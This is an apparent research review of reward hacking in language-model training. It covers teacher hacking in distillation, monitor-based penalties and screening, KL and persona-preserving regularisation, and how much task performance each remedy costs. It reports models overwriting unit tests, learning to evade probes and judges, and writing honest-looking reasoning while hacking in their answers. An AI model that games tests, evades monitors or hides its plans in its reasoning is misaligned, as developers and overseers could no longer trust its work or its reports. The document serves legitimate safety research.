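A teacher's hack rate describes the text it writes itself. During on-policy distillation it scores text that the student began, and the student may already be halfway through a hack. A short calculation shows how these two situations are related. If the teacher hacks with probability $\varepsilon$ and the student with probability $h$, the divergence over whole responses satisfies

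$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T)\;\ge\;h\ln\frac{h}{\varepsilon}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

This holds because sorting responses into two groups, hacks and everything else, cannot increase the divergence between two distributions. If the student hacks half the time and the teacher hacks once in a thousand attempts, the divergence is at least 2.8. A teacher that rarely hacks must therefore assign low probability to some tokens in a typical hacked response.

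However, as Zimmer and colleagues pointed out, a hack that includes one improbable step can still have a low total penalty if the rest of its text is predictable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an honest attempt of 500 tokens differs from the teacher's style by 0.1 per token, for a total of 50. A hack might include one token that adds 6.9 and 100 predictable tokens that add 0.01 each, for a total of 7.9. A penalty on the total would then favour the hack. If the student could match the teacher perfectly, its total would be zero and hacking would have no advantage, but a smaller student may never get that close.

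The usual form of on-policy distillation partly avoids this problem because it leaves out disagreement at later tokens, so it gives no credit for the predictable text. Protection then depends on the teacher still giving low probability to the token that begins the hack, whatever the student wrote before it.

Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, measured how strongly preceding text can change a teacher's predictions. During distillation on mathematics problems, their student often got stuck in loops, writing "I hope it is correct" 149 times in one response. They took passages that the student had repeated, built prefixes with different numbers of repetitions, and measured the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's predictions for the same text that followed. Sixteen repetitions reduced the divergence by a factor of 63. When the teacher continued from the student's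 loops, it kept repeating in 93% of cases.

Divergence may be low only because the student's earlier text makes the next token obvious, so low divergence does not show that the teacher would have written that text.

### Gaming the teacher's scores

The student may also learn to produce text that the teacher scores well but that is no better. *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) calls this *teacher hacking* and defines it as the student moving closer to the teacher while moving further from the ideal behaviour that the teacher imperfectly represents.

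Ideal behaviour is usually impossible to measure, so Tiapkin and colleagues used another model, the *oracle*, to define it. The oracle had 3 billion parameters, the teacher 800 million and the student 250 million. The teacher and student first trained on a small set of the oracle's responses. The student then learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on a summarization task, while the researchers tracked the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts not used in training.

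When the student trained repeatedly on a fixed set of the teacher's responses, it kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. This differs from ordinary overfitting, in which the student would stop getting closer to the teacher on new prompts. When either the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses throughout training, the student kept getting closer to the oracle too. The same difference between fixed and fresh data appeared in translation and instruction following, and with three different loss functions.

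When the student wrote 10% of the batches during training, its distance from the oracle levelled off instead of rising, and at 50% teacher hacking disappeared. One to three passes over a fixed dataset were also safe. With a fixed number of summaries, using more prompts with one response each worked better than fewer prompts with several responses each.

Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of teacher hacking that does not require an oracle. With fresh data, the student's distance from the teacher followed a straight line on a log-log plot against training time. The distance deviated from this trend when teacher hacking occurred on fixed data.

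The students that Yu and colleagues studied also trained on fresh responses, as on-policy distillation always does, but the share of responses containing loops rose from 16.8% before training to 48.4% afterwards. The results of the oracle experiment may have been more reassuring because its students had already learned to write reasonable summaries before distillation, whereas Yu and colleagues started from a base model that solved few of the problems and used a task that calls for long answers.

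### When the teacher rewards bad responses

*Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* compares a successful run with one that collapsed. In the collapsed run, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. The loss converged as smoothly as in the successful run, but the two runs had very different results on competition mathematics, as the table shows.

| Model | Correct | Reached the length limit | Severe repetition |
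| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Student before distillation | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after distillation | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose slightly, yet nearly every response ran on until it reached the limit. The teacher itself almost never wrote such text.

The problem was visible before training. The experimenters ranked the original student's responses by the average advantage the teacher gave their tokens. The top tenth were almost never correct, and higher-ranked responses tended to be longer and more repetitive. The low accuracy is weak evidence, because this student was almost always wrong anyway. The trend in length and repetition is stronger evidence. In the successful run, which used a different teacher and student, the highest-ranked responses were shorter and more often correct.

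Averaging disagreement with the teacher over a whole response can favour loops, because repeated tokens are predictable and add little disagreement. In another invented example, a bad response disagrees with the teacher by 0.3 at each of its first 300 tokens, then repeats itself for 7,700 tokens at 0.001 each, so its average disagreement is about 0.012. A correct response of 300 tokens with a disagreement of 0.2 at each has an average about sixteen times higher, although its total is lower. Distillation updates each token separately, but a similar bias can arise when most advantages are negative. Training then lowers the probability of nearly everything the student writes, and it lowers the probability of predictable repetition the least.

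The experimenters tried two remedies. The first was to ignore every response that reached the length limit. With the 4-billion-parameter teacher, this raised average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 10.2% to 13.2%, even though only about a tenth of the responses still contributed to training. The gain was 2.6 points with a 30-billion-parameter teacher but only 0.5 with an 8-billion-parameter one. The second remedy was to have the student imitate good solutions first, so that it rarely produced bad responses for the teacher to reward. This prevented the collapse and gave a higher average accuracy, 16.4%, partly because the student started out stronger.

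Even successful distillation mostly changed how often the student gave answers it could already produce. Given enough attempts, the original student could solve 73 problems from three years of a mathematics competition. After distillation, students solved 65 or 63 of these, depending on the teacher, and no others, but they solved most of them more reliably. If this also holds for coding, suppressing a hack on a puzzle the student can never solve would mainly replace the hack with a failed attempt.

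### From degraded text to deliberate exploits

The experiments on gamed scores all concern text that got worse, and none included a task reward that the student could exploit. *Countdown-Code* and the experiment with GPT-4o-mini concern deliberate exploits, but the problem in both was the text the teacher had written, not how it scored the student's text. It is uncertain, then, how much the findings about loops apply to reward hacks.

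Half of a rewritten test can make the other half predictable, just as one repetition makes the next predictable. A falling divergence is therefore weak evidence that hacking has stopped.

A rewritten test usually has a clear starting point, where an honest teacher can penalize it heavily. A loop, however, can develop gradually, with each repetition making the next more likely, so it may never contain a token with a large penalty. Distillation might therefore work better against test rewriting than against loops. Zimmer and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty greatly reduced the copying of tests supports this. Distillation would be more likely to fail against hacks that build up over many reasonable-looking steps.

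Hacks are also harder to filter out, because finding them requires a monitor, whereas a simple rule can find responses that reach the length limit. A hack also earns the proxy reward, so the teacher has to overcome an incentive that was absent from these experiments. In mathematics, the loops appeared even though the student was trained only on the teacher's signal. A task reward would probably have discouraged them, because a response that never finishes rarely earns any reward.

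### Disagreement about something else

If student and teacher disagree mostly about style or format, the teacher's gradient may do little to reduce hacking while still lowering task performance. In the mathematics runs of Yu and colleagues, the 1% of tokens with the most negative advantages contributed nearly half of the total gradient. The experiments had no deliberate loophole, so these tokens must have been penalized for something other than exploiting one. In a run with a loophole, similar penalties could outweigh the penalty on the token that begins a hack.

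Large disagreements also contain most of the useful information, so ignoring them would be a mistake. Yu and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over eight attempts per problem. It was 6.9% after ordinary distillation, 7.2% after training on only the 60% of positions where teacher and student agreed most, and 14.6% after training on the 20% where they disagreed most.

Much of the useful disagreement concerns tokens that the teacher would choose but the student almost never writes. The student gave such tokens a median probability of about 0.0002. With four responses per prompt, 95.5% of these tokens had less than a 1% chance of appearing. This helps explain Liu and colleagues' finding that penalties alone give the student no information about what to write instead.

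The method that Yu and colleagues propose, TIDE, also raises the probability of the teacher's most likely tokens, much as Liu and colleagues did. In addition, it limits the largest penalties by replacing the advantage $a_t$ with

$$h(a_t)=2\big(e^{a_t/2}-1\big),$$

which can never fall below −2. TIDE raised accuracy to about 20% and cut the average response from 22,395 tokens to 7,294.

TIDE's limit on penalties could be a problem if the student also trained on a hackable reward. Suppose the student overwrites the test with probability 0.5. The ordinary advantage is −3.9 if the teacher's probability is 0.01, and −8.5 if it is 0.0001. TIDE changes these to about −1.7 and −2.0, so a much more honest teacher has almost no extra effect. The teacher's weight would have to be almost 2 for the limited penalty to cancel the +3.9 that GRPO can give a rare hack. The change that makes distillation more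 stable would remove the large penalties that make an honest teacher useful.

A developer could check for some of these problems before training by adapting the ranking test from *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*. The developer would collect the student's own hacks, honest solutions and honest failures, then compare the teacher's scores for each, both averaged over the whole response and at the tokens where each hack begins. If the teacher's largest penalties fall on honest solutions, or if it scores the start of a hack no lower than ordinary code, training on its gradient is unlikely to help. The developer would need to repeat the check during training because the student's hacks may change.

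## How much task performance the steering costs

The LeetCode environment of Wong and colleagues allows an unusually full comparison of remedies because it comes with a clean run on the same problems. In the first round, the experimenters trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps on 992 medium and hard problems, then tested it on 113 other problems, sampling ten answers to each. The test prompts gave the test function various names, to check that the student had learned more than to write `run_tests()`.

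The untrained model solved about 12% of the test problems and rewrote the test, or tried to, in 0.09% of its responses. When nothing prevented it, the model found the loophole within about 80 to 100 training steps. After training, it hacked in 79% of its responses, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also overwrote the test. The student from the clean run almost never hacked.

### Penalties, screening and inoculation

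Two of the remedies used a monitor to flag responses. The penalty subtracted 3 points, the reward for a correct solution, from each flagged response, while screening dropped flagged responses from the update. The experimenters tested each remedy with a perfect monitor, which used the true labels, and with versions that had 10% or 30% of those labels flipped at random. The other monitors were a probe (a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations) and a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. The experimenters ran each combination three times and counted a run as hacked if hacks outnumbered correct solutions at any training step.

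| Monitor | Penalty | Screening | Coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | About 0% hacks | 0.9% hacks | Above the clean run with both |
| Perfect with 10% of labels flipped | 15% hacks on average, one run hacked | Less effective than the penalty | Lower, especially with the penalty |
| Probe | 0% hacks, no run hacked | One run hacked | Better than with the judge |
| Judge | No run ended above 20% hacks | Two runs hacked | Well below the perfect monitor and the probe |

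With a monitor that made no mistakes, both remedies nearly eliminated hacking without reducing task performance. These students even outscored the clean run, which the experimenters had not expected. They wondered whether something like hacking persists even without a loophole, or whether hacking goes along with poor reasoning in general. The difference was statistically significant, but the test compared average scores across problems, so it gives little indication of how much another three runs might vary. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on the coding environment and a medical one, claims only that its best interventions performed comparably to the clean run.

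Perfect screening still let through 0.9% hacks because it removed only responses that failed the real tests. Responses that solved the problem but also overwrote the test stayed in the training data, and this behavior became more common. Screening only stops rewarding hacks, without discouraging them as strongly as a penalty does.

Inoculation prompting gave partial protection that varied widely. Some students rarely hacked once the experimenters removed the prompt's request, while others had learned the hack almost completely. The prompt that protected best also lowered the coding score the most. It gave passing the tests as the student's sole objective and then described the loophole.

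### How a monitor's errors become lost performance

Across all the monitored runs, coding scores tended to be higher when the monitor was more accurate. The correlation was 0.83 for screening and 0.75 for penalties.

Suppose two of sixteen attempts solve a puzzle and the rest fail with code that compiles. GRPO gives each solution an advantage of about +2.6. If the monitor wrongly flags one of the solutions, the penalty cuts its reward from 3.5 points to 0.5, the same as a failure. Its advantage becomes −0.26, so training makes every token of that correct answer slightly less likely.

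False alarms on failed attempts also harm training. When all sixteen attempts at a puzzle fail without hacking, GRPO normally gets no training signal from them. But if a monitor wrongly flags five, those five get an advantage of −1.5 and the other eleven get +0.7, even though none is better than the others. Random errors add noise to the training signal, while systematic ones teach the student to avoid whatever the monitor tends to flag, which could be a good way of writing code.

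Inaccurate monitors also need larger penalties. Let $a$ be the monitor's accuracy, the same on hacks and honest attempts, let $P$ be the penalty, and let $s$ be the chance that an honest attempt solves the puzzle. A hack then earns $3.5-aP$ on average and an honest attempt earns $0.5+3s-(1-a)P$. Hacking pays less than honest work only if

$$P>\frac{3(1-s)}{2a-1}.$$

On a puzzle the student can never solve, the penalty needed to deter hacking must exceed 3 points with a perfect monitor, 3.75 with a 90% accurate one and 7.5 with a 70% accurate one. At 50% accuracy, no penalty is large enough. A less accurate monitor raises more false alarms, and the student must lose more points for each one.

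According to the formula, with a 3-point penalty and a 90% accurate monitor, hacking still earns more reward on average than an honest attempt on any puzzle the student solves less than 20% of the time. The untrained model solved about 20% of the training problems on average, so many must have been below that level. This is consistent with the result that one run in three hacked under these conditions. The experimenters calculated that a 4-point penalty would probably have prevented the hacking, but warned that a larger penalty would also harm honest responses more.

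*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested penalties of different sizes with the same LeetCode grading. Every response that passed the exploitable test went through a stricter check. When a hack caught by that check scored the same as a failure, the hack rate late in training ranged from 1.4% to 21.1% across three runs. When a caught hack scored as far below a failure as a pass scored above it, hacks disappeared in all three runs. The lighter penalty corresponds to exactly 3 points in the formula, at which hacking an unsolvable puzzle scores the same as failing it.

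Screening can fail because it shrinks the batch, which gives any hack that gets through more influence on the update. In one run with the probe, screening removed more than half the responses, and most of those remaining were hacks. At the same monitor accuracy, though, screening lowered coding performance by about 2.3 points less than the penalty did, on average. Screening wastes a correct solution that the monitor wrongly flags, but it doesn't train the model against that solution, as the penalty does.

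A developer can directly measure how much the steering penalizes honest solutions. *hacktrace* (2026), which trains an 8-billion-parameter model with probe penalties, records the average penalty on honest, passing solutions late in training. Under GRPO, the useful comparison is with the penalty on other responses to the same prompt, because subtracting the group average cancels any penalty that all the responses share.

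### Longer runs with realistic monitors

Wong and colleagues later trained for 400 steps, with ten runs per method, and got much worse results. In most runs, the student hacked despite a penalty from a probe or a judge. Students trained with the judge performed slightly better than the untrained model but far worse than the clean run, while those trained with the probe performed slightly worse than the untrained model. Both groups had learned to evade the monitor.

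The probe's success in the first round looks less general because that probe was trained on hacks from the same environment. The later probe was trained on other tasks, as it would have to be if the developer did not know the loophole. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in this environment did suppress hacking again, most reliably when Wong and colleagues repeated the runs that had supplied its training data.

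A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how much task performance the student would lose. Simulated monitors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even when the real ones started out more accurate. The simulated errors were random, so the student could not learn to exploit them. Four language-model judges performed similarly on a fixed test set, but students trained with one of them, GLM 5.1, solved 19.4% of the test problems, while students trained with another, Qwen3 235B, solved 12.7%. The untrained model solved about 12%, so the students trained with Qwen3 235B gained almost nothing from training.

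Stronger pressure from the monitor reduced hacking but sometimes destroyed the student's ability to do the task. Wong and colleagues tried a penalty proportional to the monitor's score, weighted twice as heavily as the reward for correctness. In 40% of these runs, the student ended up giving only wrong answers. These failed runs would look successful in a comparison of hack rates alone.

Better design helped in two other environments. In the medical environment, the student could earn half a reward by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Wong and colleagues lowered the monitor's threshold so that it missed fewer hacks, made the training problems easier, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. Compared with unmonitored training, the judge cut the hack rate by 23.2 percentage points with no loss of performance, and the probe cut it by 22.4 points with a loss of 1.2.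 Both brought the hack rate down to that of the clean run. In the other environment, where the student wrote biographies and could hack by inventing facts, the judge cut the hack rate by 86.2 points but the probe by only 9. Wong and colleagues still conclude that no intervention removed hacking completely without affecting performance.

### Restricting change under a different prompt

A KL penalty doesn't need a monitor, so it produces no false alarms. But it penalises every departure from the teacher, including those that make the student better at the task. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* compares the usual KL penalty with *persona-preserving regularisation* (PPR), which applies the penalty elsewhere.

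PPR starts from the observation that behaviour learned under one system prompt often spreads to others. The student trains under a prompt $s_{\text{tr}}$ that describes it as an expert programmer. In addition, it writes responses with no system prompt, written $s_\emptyset$, and pays a penalty if they differ from what the original model would have written. With $\pi_{\theta_0}$ for a frozen copy of the original model, the loss is

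$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPR}}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta;s_{\text{tr}})+w\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x)}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x,y)\,\|\,\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid s_\emptyset,x,y)\big)\big].$$

The teacher is the original model, and it corrects the student only under a prompt that is never used with the reward. The correction therefore penalizes a habit only if it spreads beyond the programmer prompt.

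The experiments trained Qwen3-4B for 200 steps with the LeetCode loophole. PPR and the ordinary KL penalty both had a weight of 0.05. Each table cell gives the percentage of problems solved, then the percentage of responses that were hacks.

| Training | Programmer prompt | No system prompt | "Helpful assistant" prompt | Prompt forbidding hacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.0 / 0.0 | 43.3 / 0.0 | 37.3 / 0.0 | 39.3 / 0.0 |
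| GRPO | 45.4 / 49.8 | 43.3 / 41.8 | 43.3 / 54.7 | 44.0 / 53.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 40.7 / 0.0 | 42.0 / 0.0 | 38.9 / 0.0 | 39.6 / 0.0 |
| Inoculation prompting | 39.1 / 42.7 | 40.0 / 23.3 | 39.6 / 45.1 | 37.8 / 39.1 |
| PPR | 44.2 / 0.2 | 45.1 / 0.0 | 42.7 / 0.0 | 44.9 / 0.0 |

The KL penalty stopped hacking completely but raised accuracy by an average of only 0.8 points across the four prompts, compared with 4.5 for GRPO and 4.7 for PPR. Inoculation prompting lowered accuracy by 0.4 points and left most of the hacking in place.

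The evidence is much stronger for hacking than for accuracy. The hack rates were 50% and 0%, while the accuracy gains were about 5 points on a test set of 150 problems. The untrained model's scores correspond to one answer per problem, which gives each score a standard error of about 4 points. PPR's scores had a standard deviation of up to 3.8 points between runs. There was also no clean run, so we can't tell how much of the available improvement PPR kept.

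The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to the KL penalty. The paper tests four weights for PPR and finds that even 0.01 keeps hacking at 0.7% or less under these prompts, while larger weights mainly reduce accuracy. It reports only one weight for the KL penalty, and a smaller weight might have stopped the hack with less loss of accuracy. Giving the two penalties the same weight also doesn't make them equally strong, because they apply to different text.

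### Why a penalty on all change is expensive

A rough calculation shows how a general penalty can prevent learning before it prevents hacking. Suppose the untrained model solves 38% of problems and hacks 0.1% of the time, and a pass earns 3 points. If the student turns all its failures into hacks, its average reward rises by about 1.9 points. It also diverges from the untrained model by at least 4.0, so hacking earns at most about 0.47 points of reward per unit of divergence.

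Honest learning that raises the solve rate to 45% adds only 0.21 points of reward. In principle it needs a divergence of only about 0.01, because the student just has to produce solutions it could already produce, more often. But gradient steps also change variable names, comments and the order of the code. If these changes add 0.01 per token over 300 tokens (an invented figure), honest learning adds 3 units of divergence and gains 0.07 points per unit. With any penalty coefficient between 0.07 and 0.47, the penalty would then exceed the reward gained from honest learning but not the reward gained from the hack.

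A perfect monitor avoids the problem because it does not penalise honest changes. PPR has no information about which responses hack. It might reduce task performance less than the KL penalty because the student can change its style under the programmer prompt without penalty, as long as the change does not spread beyond that prompt. The hack does spread, as the GRPO row shows, so PPR penalises it. This explanation is incomplete, because accuracy also rose in responses with no system prompt, where PPR should have discouraged the gains.

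Surprisingly, PPR also stopped hacking under the programmer prompt itself. The paper's hypothesis is that PPR makes the hack less likely under all prompts early in training, so the student rarely samples it and the reward rarely reinforces it. Supervised experiments in the same paper support this indirectly. When the training data contained hacks, so the model didn't have to discover them, Qwen3-4B with a version of PPR still hacked 74% of the time under the training prompt. Under other prompts the rate was 11%, compared with 70% without the regulariser. PPR may therefore be better at keeping a student from finding a hack than at removing one it has already learned.

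### The ceiling set by a weaker teacher

If a student is trained only to match its teacher and does so perfectly, it scores exactly as well as the teacher. The loss in task performance is serious when the only model known to be honest is an older one, such as the student before reinforcement learning.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much performance a student lost. The student was JustRL-1.5B, a mathematics model made by applying reinforcement learning to R1-Distill-1.5B. They trained it by on-policy distillation with R1-Distill-1.5B as the teacher, and its score fell almost exactly to what it had been before reinforcement learning.

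A larger teacher, R1-Distill-7B, did not prevent this. It scores slightly higher than the student, but the decline was almost the same. Li, Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two teachers give high probability to nearly the same tokens in text the student writes. The ceiling therefore depends on how the teacher would continue the student's text, and the teacher's own benchmark score can be a misleading guide to it. A developer worried about hacking may not reduce the loss by replacing the original model with a larger related one.

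Other comparisons in the same work had better results. Li, Zuo and colleagues define the *gap recovery rate* as the student's improvement divided by the teacher's initial lead. Students recovered a much larger share of the gap from teachers that had gone through further reinforcement learning than from teachers of the same size that had not. By the same measure, distillation alone recovered only about 22% of the gap in the 2025 KDRL experiment, so students often stop well short of the teacher's performance. When Yang and colleagues distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher back into the model it came from, the student recovered the whole gap.

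Adding the task reward raises the ceiling, but it does so for solutions and hacks alike. From the formula for the optimal student, with a reward of 1 for passing, the student will adopt a passing behaviour more than half the time when failure is the only alternative and the teacher's probability for that behaviour exceeds

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{1/\beta}}.$$

At $\beta=0.2$ this threshold is about 0.7%. The student can learn to solve most puzzles of a kind that the teacher solves 1% of the time, but it will also mostly hack puzzles that the teacher cannot solve and hacks 1% of the time. If the teacher finds a solution less often than it writes a hack, no value of $\beta$ lets the student learn the solution while preventing the hack. An honest but weak teacher is therefore best suited to tasks where the student needs reliability more than new skills. Methods that use the teacher only as a direction,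 such as OPRD, avoid the ceiling but keep the hack as an optimum.

### Losing readable reasoning

Steering could also make the student harder to supervise, which test scores don't measure. Many models write out their reasoning before answering, and a monitor can check it for plans to hack. Steering might remove those plans from the reasoning but leave the hacks in the answers.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, came across this while studying something else. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they trained open-weight models on competitive programming problems with three built-in loopholes, such as ending the program with a success code before the tests ran. In the main setting, they described the loopholes in the system prompt, asked the model not to use them, and told it that its reasoning must match its output.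 The problems were very hard, passing the tests earned 4 points, and most models learned to hack.

Golechha and colleagues compared runs with no KL penalty to runs with a coefficient of 0.02. In the penalised runs, the reasoning often described a genuine attempt at the problem, but the answer contained a hack. They call this *unfaithful* reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the two runs had similar hack rates, but the penalised one had far more unfaithful reasoning. They declined to claim that the penalty caused this because they had not repeated the comparison with more random seeds.

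Three months later, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with three seeds on a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, changing only the KL penalty. Reasoning was less faithful with the penalty in all three seeds. They also tried Qwen-2.5-32B, which often reasoned unfaithfully without a penalty and almost always did with one.

The proposed mechanism depends on the hack being easy. The same three hacks work on every problem, so a student that has learned them gains nothing by reasoning about them first. The reward then doesn't favour one kind of reasoning over another, and the KL penalty pulls the reasoning back towards what the original model would write, which is an honest attempt. The penalty made up only about 2% to 3% of the total loss, but nothing opposed it here. If the student had to work out each hack, the reward would reinforce the reasoning that led to it.

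A reader commenting on the follow-up describes the same choice in terms of the KL penalty. Reasoning that plans a hack is improbable under the original model, so the student is penalised for the reasoning. If the student writes honest-looking reasoning and then hacks, the penalty falls on the answer instead, because the hack is improbable after such reasoning. Training favours hiding the plan if this second penalty is smaller. The reader also points out that this explanation must be incomplete, because applying the KL penalty only to the answer should then have made the reasoning faithful. When Golechha and colleagues tried that, unfaithful reasoning fell by only about half.

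Subtracting half a point for unfaithful reasoning worked better, and the student then described its hacks openly. But a language model judged the faithfulness, and Golechha and colleagues worry that training against such a judge could eventually make the judge less reliable. They also found that models that reasoned faithfully about their hacks behaved worse in separate misalignment tests.

The researchers are unsure how much the finding matters. The loopholes were few and simple, and the models learned of them from the prompt. It isn't publicly known whether leading companies use KL penalties in this kind of training, and their models may already reason more faithfully. The evidence for the effect is fairly consistent within this narrow setting, but it comes from one team and one set of hacks.

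Golechha and colleagues add that on-policy distillation can put the same kind of pressure on reasoning, although they did not test it. An honest teacher assigns low probability to sentences that plan a hack, just as the original model does. The worst outcome would be a teacher signal strong enough to remove those sentences but too weak to stop the hacking. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, a coefficient of 0.05 stopped hacking completely, but the two experiments used different models and problems, so 0.05 may not be enough elsewhere. A developer who adds a teacher could limit the risk by tracking the hack rate with a check that does not read the reasoning.

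### When steering costs nothing

Whether steering lowers task performance depends on what would have happened without it. Once the student can pass every time by rewriting the test, it has no incentive to keep solving problems, and its skill can decay. In some first-round LeetCode runs, responses that both solved the problem and overwrote the test became rarer late in training, and responses that only overwrote the test replaced them. When the unsteered student loses this much skill, even a crude remedy such as a KL penalty can improve true performance. The clearest case is the small coding model that copied its tests. It produced many more sound solutions with the penalty than without it.

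Hacking takes time to erode a student's skill, however. In the PPR experiment, students trained with GRPO alone had learned to hack within 200 steps but still solved more problems than the untrained model. There, the KL penalty lowered accuracy by about 3.7 points compared with no steering. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* also suggests that a student can tamper constantly without losing all its skill. In one of its designs, at least 90% of responses tampered with the tests at every level of difficulty, but the share that counted as hacks was 30 points higher on the hardest third of problems than on the easiest third. On the easier problems, the student often overwrote the test and also solved the problem.

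Wong and colleagues found that students trained on hard problems lost more performance when they discovered the hack. Among students that hacked, with or without a monitor, those trained on easier problems scored about 4 points higher on the same test set than those trained on hard ones. Students may solve easier problems honestly often enough for training to keep reinforcing honest solutions.

A developer deciding whether to steer does not know in advance if a run will hack. Suppose, using invented figures, that a clean run would solve 22% of the test problems, a hacked run 10% and a steered run 16%. On the hard LeetCode set, where every unmonitored run hacked, steering would raise the score by 6 percentage points. On the easy set, where 60% of unmonitored runs hacked, the average without steering would be 14.8%, so steering would raise it by only about 1 point. If the reward had no loophole,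 steering would lower the score by 6 points.
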